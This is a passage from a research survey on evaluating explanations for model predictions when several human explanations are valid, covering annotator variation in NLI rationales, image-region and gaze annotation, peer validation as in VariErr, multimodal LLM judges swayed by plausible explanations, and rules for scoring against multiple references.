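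*LiTEx* (2025) classifies explanations by the type of reason they give, using eight categories that include word meaning, sentence structure, information missing from the passage, everyday facts and social norms. Its data are 1,002 items from e-SNLI, an earlier dataset with three written explanations per item. For 613 of these items (61%), the explanations fell into more than one category. Because the writers had to justify a label they were given, the dataset shows the different ways people defend a label, which may differ from how they arrive at one.

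The 61% should be treated with caution for two reasons. The researchers split some long explanations into parts, which turned 3,006 explanations into 3,108, so a single person could account for two categories. This can affect at most 102 items, and even without them about half of the items would show variation. More seriously, explanations in different categories can give substantially the same reason. "Tall and short are not the same" counts as word meaning, while "a man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as logical conflict, but most readers would probably call these the same reason. Conversely, two explanations that rely on different everyday facts fall into the same category.

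*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the LiTEx categories to LiveNLI and to VariErr, a similar dataset of 500 items. The study looked at four annotators in each dataset. When all four had chosen the same label, two explanations of an item fell into the same category 62% of the time in LiveNLI and 76% of the time in VariErr. The LiveNLI figure is based on only about 25 items.

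| Source | What counts as a different reason | How often, given the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, LiveNLI | researchers' reading of the explanations | 16 of 122 items (13%) |
| *LiTEx*, e-SNLI | more than one category among an item's explanations | 613 of 1,002 items (61%) |
| Hong and colleagues, LiveNLI | two explanations in different categories | 38% of pairs |
| Hong and colleagues, VariErr | two explanations in different categories | 24% of pairs |

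The e-SNLI result would be roughly 45% if it were also counted in pairs. The two LiveNLI rows come from the same explanations, so the gap between 13% and 38% must come largely from the counting method. Jiang and colleagues were mainly studying why labels differed and noted within-label variation along the way, which suggests that 13% is an undercount. The categories probably overcount variation when they separate explanations that differ mostly in wording.

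Some of the variation depends on who writes the explanation. In LiveNLI, one of the four annotators relied on social norms and similar background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. To test how recognizable such habits are, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of VariErr's four annotators had written a label and its explanation, after reducing the influence of the item's content. It was right 57.3% of the time for single annotations, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by one person. Some of what distinguishes the annotators is writing style, such as the length of their explanations, rather than the reasons they give. Still, if one person explains every item in a dataset, the dataset will reflect that person's habits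 throughout, and checking the annotations one at a time is unlikely to reveal them.

A small panel can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Jiang and colleagues included 12 items that five earlier annotators had labelled unanimously, intending to catch careless workers. With ten or more new annotators, these items also received a range of labels, many with legitimate explanations. The variety of words in the explanations levelled off after about five explanations per label. This is a rough guide to how many to collect, though an explanation can use new words without giving a new reason.

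The percentages do not carry over to images. A category such as sentence structure has no counterpart in a photograph, and people can argue more over whether one sentence follows from another than over whether a picture shows a robin. But two people can circle the same bird's head for different reasons, just as annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx*, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

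### Regions that people mark

In a small pilot study, Schuessler and Weiß (2019, *Minimalistic Explanations*) showed four volunteers photographs of seven everyday objects. The volunteers named each object and marked the regions most relevant to their decision. If in doubt, they were to choose regions whose removal would make the object much harder to identify. Schuessler and Weiß conclude that explanations are "unique to the explainer" and that a decision can have more than one reasonable explanation.

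The pilot is weaker evidence about differences between people than this suggests, because Schuessler and Weiß did not measure how far the four volunteers' markings overlapped. They compared the human markings with regions chosen by LIME, an algorithm that looks for the patches of an image that best support a classifier's label. Fifteen participants returned a questionnaire about the two sets. When they saw a human and a LIME explanation together with the original photograph, they could tell which was which 82.5% of the time, which shows that people and LIME choose different regions. Schuessler and Weiß base their claim that several explanations can be reasonable on remarks from participants, who did not expect two explanations to look alike but did expect them to fit their intuition.

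The pilot is more informative about what a marked region leaves out. Volunteers often circled overlapping or connected parts and said they chose the label because of how the parts were arranged. One person, who mistook a bottle opener for a key, covered nearly the whole object with circles for this reason. If someone else had drawn a single outline around the object, the two explanations would have had a near-perfect overlap score, even though only the first was about how the parts fit together.

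Asking people to rank regions has a different drawback. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß et al., 2023) describes a 2019 experiment led by a different Zhang from those behind the pointing game and Saliency-Bench. Participants saw pictures of complex scenes divided into 50 segments and ranked the segments by relevance to the classification. They ranked the segments of the main object highest and gave little weight to its surroundings. A second group then saw the segments one by one and tried to name the class. They needed fewer segments when the order came from a neural network, which had given more weight to the surroundings, than when it came from people.

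Müller and colleagues are not surprised by this result. People asked to pick the most relevant segments for an object will naturally pick the object first, whether or not they used those parts to recognize it. If the instruction leads all annotators to mark the whole object, their marks will agree closely even if one person recognized the animal by its ears and another by its tail.

### How the method shapes the answer

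A drawing or a ranking records what people believe was relevant, which may not be what they used. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das and colleagues (2016) tried to measure what people used more directly. They showed participants a blurred photograph with a question about it, and participants rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen the parts that would help them answer. The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, has maps of the sharpened areas for 58,475 question-image pairs in its training set and 1,374 in its validation set.

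Das and colleagues checked the maps by showing the sharpened pictures to a second group of people and asking them the same questions. If a map had revealed too little, these people would answer wrongly. This tests sufficiency, with a person in place of the classifier. Two quite different regions of the same picture could each pass, so passing does not show that the annotator found the only good region or even the best one.

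Deblurring maps have their own distortions. The crowdsourcing site's pay rewarded speed, which Das and colleagues note encouraged people to sharpen as little as possible. Someone who had found one sufficient clue had no reason to look for a second. People also had to explore before they knew where the answer was, so the maps can include irrelevant regions. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) also points out this source of noise. Finally, people may have relied on parts they could recognize through the blur, which the maps would omit if nobody sharpened them.

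Das and colleagues compared people's maps with those of question-answering models by reducing both to a 14 by 14 grid, ranking the squares by attention and correlating the two rankings. The same method can compare two people's maps. A low correlation would show that the two people sharpened different parts of the image, but the cause could be that they had different reasons for their answers, that they took different routes to the same clue, or that one of them sharpened more of the image.

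With eye tracking, people don't need to know or report which parts of an image they used. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, used it to build the human saliency benchmark (HSB). They showed 62 people 160 photographs, each with its label, and recorded their eye movements while they typed an explanation of why the object deserved that label. In a pilot, 20 of these people first looked at the photographs freely, for five seconds each, and then did the explanation task. Their gaze was more concentrated on a few features when they had to explain the label. The explanation task always came second, so familiarity with the pictures may account for some of the change, but the pilot still gives reason not to treat records of free viewing as explanations.

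People also differed from one another on the same task. A statistical analysis sorted the 62 participants into an "explorative" group, whose gaze spread widely over the object's features, and a "focused" group, who looked at only a few. The reported tests imply that the groups had 47 and 15 people, respectively. Because the analysis divides people into two groups, it does not show that there are exactly two ways of looking.

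Yang and colleagues kept only the explorative group's eye movements for the benchmark. Two data scientists had rated the typed explanations, and participants with a more explorative gaze tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48 after controlling for English proficiency). This is a sensible way to choose thorough explainers, but it removes about a quarter of the participants, some of whom may have looked at a single feature that was enough for the label. The ratings don't rule this out, because the raters may have preferred explanations that mention more features. The benchmark therefore represents one style of explaining rather than the full range of participants' reasons.

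Gaze is also an imperfect record of people's reasons. Müller and colleagues point out that people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at anything eye-catching, whether or not it is relevant. In an earlier study, they found that drawings resembled the maps produced by explanation methods more closely than gaze did, and that the choice between drawings and gaze mattered most for pictures of single objects. Evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same saliency map depending on whether they score it against drawings or gaze.

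Written explanations are less ambiguous than marks, but they depend on people knowing their own reasons and listing them all. Riedler and colleagues asked for a single short sentence, and someone who recognized a cat by both its face and its tail might well mention only the face. Two such people could give different reasons and still accept each other's, and they would then differ only in what they chose to report.

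### How common are differing reasons?

In the text studies, about a quarter to just under half of the pairs of explanations for the same label gave different kinds of reason. The share depends heavily on the items and on what counts as different. The image studies give no comparable figure. Riedler and colleagues have suitable explanations but counted changes between caption and photograph. The other studies collected image regions or eye movements, or compared people with a machine.

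Explanations could differ more or less often for image labels than for text. People rarely disagree about whether a bird is a peacock, so they might also agree on the reason, but one person may name the neck and another the tail. Benchmarks that collect marks from many people per image, such as the one by Mohseni, Block and Ragan with ten annotators, can show how much the marks vary. The marks alone do not show how much of that variation comes from different reasons, careless outlines or mistakes.

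To measure directly how much explanations differ, researchers would give several people the same photograph, label and alternative label, so that they all answer the same question. Each person would mark a region, write down the reason for choosing it, and then say whether the others' reasons would also justify the label. If one person marked the husky's muzzle and another marked its eyes, the marks alone would show only that the regions don't overlap. The written reasons would explain the choices, but researchers would also need each person's judgment of the other's reason to tell whether the two disagree or each named one of several reasons that both accept.

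## How can a valid alternative be told from a mistake?

If two people mark different parts of a husky in an image, both may have good reasons, or one may have made a mistake. To tell which, an evaluator needs a standard of validity other than a match with one person's annotation.

Such a standard could include up to four requirements:

- *Presence*: the feature is in the image.
- *Support*: the feature counts in favour of the label.
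- *Separation*: the feature favours the label over its rivals.
- *Acceptance*: competent people agree, on reflection, that it is a good reason.

An explanation can meet some of these and fail others. Suppose a photograph shows a husky lying on a porch with its tail out of view, and the rival label is "wolf".

| Reason given for "husky" | Presence | Support | Separation from "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
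| blue eyes | yes | yes | yes |
| pointed ears | yes | yes | no |
| curled tail | no | yes | yes |
| wooden porch | yes | hardly | yes |

Most people would probably accept the blue eyes. They might also accept the ears if nobody had mentioned wolves, since pointed ears help distinguish a husky from many other dogs. The tail would be an excellent reason if the photograph showed it. People would probably disagree about the porch, because wolves rarely lie on porches but you can't tell a dog's breed from one.

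Each requirement calls for different evidence. An evaluator can check presence by looking at the picture, but needs some knowledge of huskies to judge support and of the rival labels to judge separation. Acceptance depends on people's judgment, and people may accept the curled tail only because they did not check whether it was visible. Meeting all four requirements does not show which features the classifier used. It may have relied on the porch even if its explanation names the eyes.

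### Asking annotators to check one another

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to test acceptance on reflection. They worked with natural language inference and recruited four annotators, who were Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each annotator gives every item one or more labels and writes a one-sentence explanation for each label. For 500 items, this produced 1,933 explanations.
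2. At least a month later, the same four people see all the explanations for each item, including their own, without the writers' names.
3. They judge whether each explanation makes sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". This produced 7,732 judgments.
4. The researchers count an explanation as *self-validated* if its own writer answers "yes", and as *peer-validated* if at least two of the other three annotators do. A label is an *error* if none of its explanations is self-validated.

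The annotators do not have to agree on one label or one explanation, so several answers to the same item can survive.

| | Before checking | Self-validated | Peer-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (89%) | 1,601 (83%) |
| Different labels, summed over the 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average number of labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement on labels (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

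By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Considerable variation remained after the check, with an average of 1.5 labels per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. This presumably counts items with at least one explanation that its writer no longer endorsed, since 129 erroneous labels cannot occur in 188 items. The rise in agreement is weak evidence that the procedure removed the right answers, because discarding answers that most peers reject tends to raise agreement whether or not they were mistakes.

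Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. In one item, the passage gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement is that the newspaper item can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the passage mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The annotator later rejected this explanation, presumably after noticing that a lowest price does not rule out a higher one, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is therefore an error under the self-validation rule but valid under the peer rule.

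Writers know what they meant and can recognize a slip, such as a misread sentence, which is a good reason to let them make the final decision. But they may also defend a bad explanation, or give up a good one after seeing that everybody else wrote something different. Peers were stricter overall. They rejected 332 explanations, while writers failed to endorse 221 of their own. The two verdicts differed most for the label "neutral". Of the 153 such explanations that failed at least one check, 92 failed only the peers' check.

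Rarity is also a poor test of error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error and measured the rankings by average precision, which is higher when the true errors are near the top. A random ranking scored 14.7. Ranking labels by how few of 100 earlier crowdworkers had chosen them scored 32.5, while ranking them by how few "yes" judgments they received from the writer's three peers scored 46.5. Ranking them by judgments from the language model GPT-4, collected in much the same way as the peers', scored 31.3. Part of the peers' advantage over the crowd may come from belonging to the same small group as the writers, because ranking labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them scored 40.8.

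Chen and colleagues later trained language models to imitate individual VariErr annotators and treated the other annotators' responses to the same item as valid alternatives, not as mistakes. This is a sensible default because the four annotators have stable habits, but they rejected about one in nine of their own explanations when they checked them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses both sets of VariErr annotations to estimate how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ. Both matter for validation, since an annotator may reject an explanation because the item is hard or because the annotator is strict.

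### What an image version would need

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their procedure to work for other tasks but tried it only on English text. The dataset by Riedler and colleagues would be a natural first test on images, because it already has labels and written explanations from five people for each of 225 photographs. If all five judged every explanation, they would make 5,625 judgments, or 1,125 each. The VariErr annotators each spent about 15 hours on 1,933 judgments, or roughly 28 seconds per judgment. At that pace, each person would need just under nine hours to judge the explanations.

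The procedure would need some changes for image classification. VariErr defines errors only for labels, and a label is not an error if at least one of its explanations is self-validated. If everyone called an animal a husky and one person gave the sofa behind it as the reason, the label would not count as an error as long as another explanation was self-validated. When people agree on the label but give different reasons, researchers have to accept or reject each explanation separately.

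The question "Does this explanation make sense for the label?" would also have to change, because it combines presence, support and separation in one answer. That may be adequate for a short passage that a judge can reread in seconds, but a photograph has many more details to check. Judges could instead be asked separately whether they can see the feature, whether it favours the label, and whether it favours the label over a named rival. They would need both the marked region and the written reason. Their answers would then show whether a rejected explanation described something that was not there or cited a real feature that was not enough evidence for the label.

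### Rating explanations directly

Even a list of validated alternatives may omit a good explanation that a model produces. Direct rating avoids this problem by having people judge the model's explanation itself. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, used this approach for a dataset called PASTA. They took 1,000 images from four datasets and applied 20 explanation methods to several classifiers. Some methods produce saliency maps, while others list named concepts. Twenty-four people trained for the task rated the results on a five-point scale, with five rating each explanation.

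Four of the six questions concern the explanation as it stands: whether it is consistent with how the rater would explain the predicted class, whether it can be trusted, whether it is easy to understand, and whether people of different backgrounds would understand it. The other two concern how much the explanation changed after the researchers altered the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues report 21,100 explanations and 633,000 ratings, which fits five raters per explanation and six questions. But they also write that each participant had to annotate 147 explanations. This would give 3,528 ratings per question, not the 105,500 needed to reach the total, so one of these figures must be wrong or refer to a different unit.

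On average, raters preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts. They also appeared to agree well with each other. On the question about consistency with their own explanation, a randomly chosen rater's score agreed with the most common of the five scores at a weighted kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. This probably overstates the agreement between raters, because the chosen rater's score is normally one of the five.

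The consistency question measures how well a map matches the rater's own explanation, which is not quite the same as validity. Someone who would explain "husky" by the muzzle could honestly give a low rating to a map that highlights the blue eyes and still consider the eyes a good reason. The reference is then an unwritten explanation that changes from rater to rater. VariErr avoids this problem because its judges decide whether an explanation makes sense, not whether they would have given it.

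High ratings are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared answers to the consistency question with four versions of a faithfulness test and found correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. Ratings can also reflect user biases, as Mohseni, Block and Ragan found.

In a further experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings and used its predictions to adjust saliency maps from RISE. When the predicted rating was the only criterion, the maps began to highlight spurious areas and leave out others. The program may be partly to blame, since its predictions for unfamiliar images and methods correlated with people's scores at only about 0.5. But tuning any method to a judge's ratings, whether the judge is a person or a program, can favor explanations that score well because of the judge's mistakes.

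### Scoring presence and separation

An evaluator can test whether an explanation meets particular requirements instead of asking for an overall impression. *Believing Without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents two scores for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The paper focuses on users who cannot see the image, such as blind people who ask about a photograph they have taken.

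*Visual fidelity* corresponds to presence. A language model turns the explanation into yes/no questions about visible details, such as "Is the person wearing a helmet?", and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

*Contrastiveness* corresponds to separation. The method hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, turns each answer into a statement, and uses a language model to estimate how strongly the explanation implies each statement. If P(a) is the estimated probability that the explanation implies answer a, and a₀ is the answer the model chose, then

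contrastiveness = P(a₀) / Σ P(a), with the sum taken over all possible answers.

In one example from He and colleagues, the task is to choose the word that describes a surface from "barren", "crowded", "minimalist" and "empty". The correct answer is "crowded", but the model LLaVA chose "empty". Its explanation was that there were no other objects on the surface and that a black cat in front of a computer screen emphasized the emptiness. This explanation scored 0.96 out of 1 on an older measure, which tests only whether an explanation justifies the chosen answer. It scored 0.50 on visual fidelity, because the checking model confirmed only half of the details, and 0.39 on contrastiveness, presumably because an uncluttered surface could also be minimalist or barren.

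He and colleagues then tested whether the scores helped people. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and decided whether the answer was correct. For each of two datasets, the researchers used 100 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly, and collected three responses per question in each condition. On the multiple-choice dataset, showing the product of the two scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. It reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points and the rate at which they rejected correct ones by 5.3 points. These figures exclude responses in which participants said they were unsure.

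The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. He and colleagues chose the 100 questions by drawing 50 random samples and keeping the one whose scores best matched the model's accuracy, though they report a similar match on the full set. Participants also seem to have responded to the number rather than to what it measured, since results hardly changed when the display labelled it a general "AI confidence". They would probably have trusted a misleading number in the same way.

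He and colleagues mainly tested whether the scores distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. That is a different test from whether they distinguish valid reasons from invalid ones, since a correct answer can come with a bad reason. In a direct check, one expert judged 100 explanations and agreed moderately with the scores (a kappa of 0.51 for visual fidelity and 0.44 for contrastiveness). Contrastiveness also requires a fixed list of possible answers. An image classifier has such a list, so the score might suit written explanations of its labels better than answers to open questions.

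### When a plausible explanation misleads the judge

Human judgments are slow and expensive, and many evaluators now judge explanations with multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. Such a model can assess an explanation that no annotator anticipated, but a persuasive explanation may lead it to accept a claim that the image contradicts.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges for this weakness. The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with one proposed answer; 96 of these answers were wrong and 84 were correct. The judges saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but were not told the correct answer. They rated the proposed answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers changed only the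 explanation that came with the answer.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw an explanation, by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification and 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as a plain justification. Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

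The judges also accepted more correct answers, so they had become more lenient in general. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong. Let z convert a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, and let W and R be the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects. Then

- discriminability is d′ = z(W) − z(R), and
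- the decision criterion is c = ½[z(W) + z(R)], where a lower value means more willingness to accept.

Calculated from the averages in the table, c moves from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while d′ changes only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the values separately for each judge and also found a clear average shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discriminability. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the additional correct acceptances nearly offset the additional mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the shift.

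Generic text with no details about the image made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges evidently noticed whether an explanation supported the answer, but were less reliable at noticing when the image contradicted it. They did use the image, though. In a separate check with 11 of the judges, replacing it with a blank one lowered discriminability in 40 of 44 comparisons.

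Another test is especially relevant to saliency maps. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers to questions about objects in photographs when given no explanation, and 57.5% when given a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the wrong answer, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box seems to have made the wrong answers more convincing, even though it showed only where the object was, not that the answer was correct.

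The effect varied by judge. On the main set, the eight open models lost about 20 percentage points on average, while two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when shown explanations. But Luna became more lenient on the set about objects in photographs. Instructing judges to be cautious, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not for every model.

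These results give evaluators a reason not to let a multimodal model decide by itself whether an unfamiliar explanation is acceptable, particularly if a model wrote that explanation to sound convincing. However, the judges in this study assessed answers, not whether an explanation was a valid alternative, and the results do not show that people who can see the image would be misled to the same extent.

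### Fixed references and open judgment

A fixed reference rejects valid reasons that the annotator did not mention, so a model that happens to use the annotator's preferred feature has an advantage over one that uses an equally good feature. Open judgment can accept wrong reasons that sound good, which gives a model that writes persuasively an advantage over one that expresses a better reason badly. Errors from a fixed reference are at least consistent, so other researchers can find and correct them, whereas a judge's errors may change with the wording of each explanation.

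Evaluators can reduce the problem by using open judgment before they score any model. They would collect explanations from several people, have the group check them as in VariErr, and use the accepted ones as references. Because the judges would not yet have seen any model's output, a persuasive model could not influence the reference list. The list would still be incomplete, so people would review any explanation that matched nothing on it instead of automatically counting it as wrong. Reviewers could check whether the feature is in the image before reading the argument for why it matters.

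Evaluators also need to measure how often reviewers are wrong, which they can do by mixing in explanations they know to be sound and others they have deliberately made faulty, such as one that mentions the husky's curled tail when the tail is out of view. The review is too strict if reviewers reject many of the sound explanations and too lenient if they accept many of the faulty ones. A lenient review may be tolerable when the aim is to collect possible reasons for "robin". In a medical setting, a convincing false reason could lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, so evaluators should prefer a stricter review, even if it rejects some valid alternatives.

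## How does a score change when several explanations count as correct?

When reviewers accept several explanations of the same image, an evaluator has to combine several comparisons into one score. The method it uses can raise or lower a model's score, or change which of two models ranks higher.

### The case against a single reference

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations written or highlighted in text. They warn that when several explanations are plausible but a dataset contains only one, a model that gives a different one can be "penalized unfairly". They recommend collecting several explanations per item when the task is subjective or correct explanations vary. Of the ten datasets in their review that pair visual material with free-text explanations, four have more than one explanation for at least some items.

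Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, apply the argument to self-explanations, the reasons a language model writes for its own answers. Their example is hate speech, where people with different backgrounds may give the same post different labels and reasons, so a single reference would make one perspective the standard. They limit the argument to ambiguous or subjective tasks. The robin example suggests that it applies more widely, since the head and the wing can both be good reasons for the label even when nobody doubts it.

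Two studies of other tasks provide evidence. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) scores the steps of a model's solution to science and mathematics problems that include images. When a problem had several correct solutions, the same model output could get substantially different scores depending on which solution served as the reference. *GEAR* (2025) studies abductive reasoning, in which a model proposes a hypothesis to explain some observations. It took 17,835 hypotheses that fitted up to four observations and checked them against up to four more that had been held back. The share that still fitted fell with each new observation, but some hypotheses fitted all four. A benchmark with one "gold" hypothesis would count the others as wrong, although more observations might still rule some of them out.

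A system whose answers are all valid can still score poorly if the references include only a few of the valid answers. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) had crowdworkers correct 52 short sentences and estimated from the results that a sentence has about 1,350 different corrections on average, most of them rare. Other people who judged the corrections accepted even the rarest ones 78% of the time. Choshen and Abend then simulated a perfect system that always gives a valid correction and chooses among them as people do. With two references per sentence, it scored only 0.42 out of 1 on F0.5, a measure that combines precision and recall and gives precision more weight. Even with 20 references, its output exactly matched one of them only about half the time.

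The problem is milder for image regions than for grammar correction, because IoU gives partial credit for a near match and a robin has far fewer recognizable parts than a sentence has possible corrections. Written rationales are closer to grammar correction, since people can word one reason in many ways.

A single reference can also reward models for avoiding cases with many right answers. Suppose a grammar checker estimates an 80% chance that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of producing a valid correction, but the references contain only 30% of the corrections people would make. Changing the phrase earns credit with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while leaving it alone earns credit with a probability of 0.20, so the score favours leaving it alone. If the references covered 50% of the corrections, the probability of credit for changing the phrase would rise to 0.30, making that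 the better choice. Choshen and Abend found that the grammar systems they studied made far fewer changes than people. By the same logic, a developer who tunes an explanation method against one annotation per image has a reason to prefer maps of the most commonly marked feature, even if the classifier used another.

### Seven ways to combine references

Let S be the region from the model's map and R₁, …, Rₙ the regions that n annotators marked. Let s(S, R) be the score for one comparison, here IoU. The evaluator can use any of these rules:

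- *One random reference*: s(S, Rⱼ), where the evaluator draws annotator j at random.
- *Mean*: (1/n) Σᵢ s(S, Rᵢ).
- *Best match*: maxᵢ s(S, Rᵢ).
- *Union*: s(S, R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ), which uses every cell that anyone marked.
- *Intersection*: s(S, R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ), which uses only the cells that everyone marked.
- *Majority vote*: s(S, M), where M contains the cells that more than half of the annotators marked.
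- *Weighted mask*: Σ min(S(p), w(p)) / Σ max(S(p), w(p)), summed over all cells p. Here w(p) is the share of annotators who marked p, and S(p) is 1 inside the model's region and 0 outside it.

The random-reference, mean and best-match rules keep the annotations separate. The other four rules merge them into one reference before the comparison.

Suppose three people explain why a picture shows a certain bird. Annotator A marks the head (10 cells), B marks the wing (15 cells) and C marks both (25 cells). Model X's map covers 12 of the wing cells. Model Y's map covers 5 of the head cells and 20 cells of background.

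| Reference or rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.17 |
| B alone | 0.80 | 0 |
| C alone | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Best match | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Union | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Majority vote | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Intersection | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted mask | 0.39 | 0.09 |

If the dataset contained only A's annotation, Y would score 0.17 and X would score 0, even though four-fifths of Y's region is background and X lies entirely on the bird. Under best-match scoring, X scores 0.80 and Y scores 0.17.

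Scoring against one randomly chosen reference gives, on average, the same result as taking the mean score across all references, but with more noise. Using more pictures reduces the noise but not the penalty. Over many pictures like this one, X would still average 0.43, because a third of the comparisons would be with someone who marked only the head.

Taking the union makes the head and wing together the correct answer, so a map that matches B's wing exactly scores only 15/25 = 0.60. The majority vote gives the same result here because C marked both parts. If three people had marked only the head and two only the wing, the vote would keep only the head, and a perfect map of the wing would score 0. The intersection is empty because A and B marked no cells in common, so every map scores 0.

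The weighted mask gives each of the 25 cells a weight of 2/3, since two of the three annotators marked it. X scores 8/(12 + 8.67) = 0.39. A region with a hard edge can score at most 0.67 on this picture, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean the region is a third short of perfect.

Sometimes the people who label the images have their answers combined before an evaluator sees them, so the rule is already chosen. According to *UC-Net* (2020), researchers who study how to detect eye-catching objects commonly have several people label an image and then combine the labels by majority vote. A mask that looks like one person's outline may therefore come from several people's labels.

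### Changes of rank in real data

*WiSeBE* (2018) compared two programs that divide transcripts into sentences, using ten transcripts and three human references. One program scored higher on five transcripts against one reference, but on only two and three against the others.

In *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013) ranked four detection programs in each of four tasks, using individual annotations and several merged versions as the reference. The tasks were to find boundaries in ordinary photographs, fissures in aerial images, landslides in satellite images and blood vessels in pictures of the retina. The ranking depended on which reference was used in every task except landslides, where the annotators agreed closely. The program in first place usually stayed there, but one blood-vessel detector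 could come second, third or last.

In the fissure task, all 13 annotators agreed on only 0.7% of the pixels that at least one of them had marked. When Lampert and colleagues kept only the pixels that at least three-quarters of the annotators had marked, a different program came first. None of the 13 individual annotations produced that ranking.

Majority voting tended to give much higher scores than individual annotations did. The features that most annotators mark are usually the most obvious ones, which programs also find easily. The union, which includes every feature that any annotator marked, tended to give low scores. Lampert and colleagues suggest using scores from the union and from a high-agreement mask as rough lower and upper bounds on performance. If two programs' ranges overlap a lot, the evidence that one is better is weak.

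The annotators in these tasks were all trying to outline the same thing, so it is reasonable to treat their marks as imperfect measurements of one answer. But an image may have several correct explanations, so a vote among annotators can remove a correct explanation instead of a measurement error.

### The price of accepting more explanations

Adding a reference can raise a best-match score but never lower it. Suppose a map has a 20% chance of matching any one reference by luck. If the matches are independent, the chance of matching at least one of five references is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five annotators marked the same region, the chance stays at 20%. If the references differ so much that the map can match only one at a time, the five chances add up to 100%.

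Some of the increase may be deserved. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) found that F1, which weights precision and recall equally, severely underestimated the quality of models' answers as judged by people. Adding references made F1 a better estimate of human judgment. Extra references can therefore correct an unfair penalty while also making lucky matches more common.

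To separate the two effects, evaluators need a *chance baseline*, the score an uninformed map would get under the same rule and references. Suppose the bird picture has 100 cells and the evaluator uses the pointing game. A random point hits A's reference 10% of the time and at least one of the three references 25% of the time. If a model's hit rate over many such pictures rose from 30% with A's references to 45% with all three, a common correction, (hit rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline), would give 0.22 before and 0.27 after, so most of the gain would come from the larger target.

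With IoU, evaluators can shift the map to random positions or score it against annotations of other pictures. They can also score a map that marks the whole picture. In the bird example, such a map has a best-match IoU of 0.25, higher than Y's 0.17.

Best match is also vulnerable to mistakes in the references. If a careless fourth annotator marked the branch under the bird, a map that showed the same part of the branch would get a perfect best-match score, but a mean score of only 0.25 if the branch did not overlap with the other marks. Evaluators who use best match should therefore have the annotations checked first, for example with the VariErr procedure.

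Scores are comparable only if every picture and every model is scored against the same number of references. Otherwise, pictures with more references are easier, and scores look better on a benchmark with ten references per picture than on one with three. The solution is to choose a number m, calculate the best match within every possible set of m references, and average the results.

| References used | Model X | Model Y |
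|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

With one reference, this average equals the mean score. The mean does not rise systematically as annotators are added, so it is easier to compare across datasets, but it still penalizes valid alternative explanations.

### Comparing a model with people

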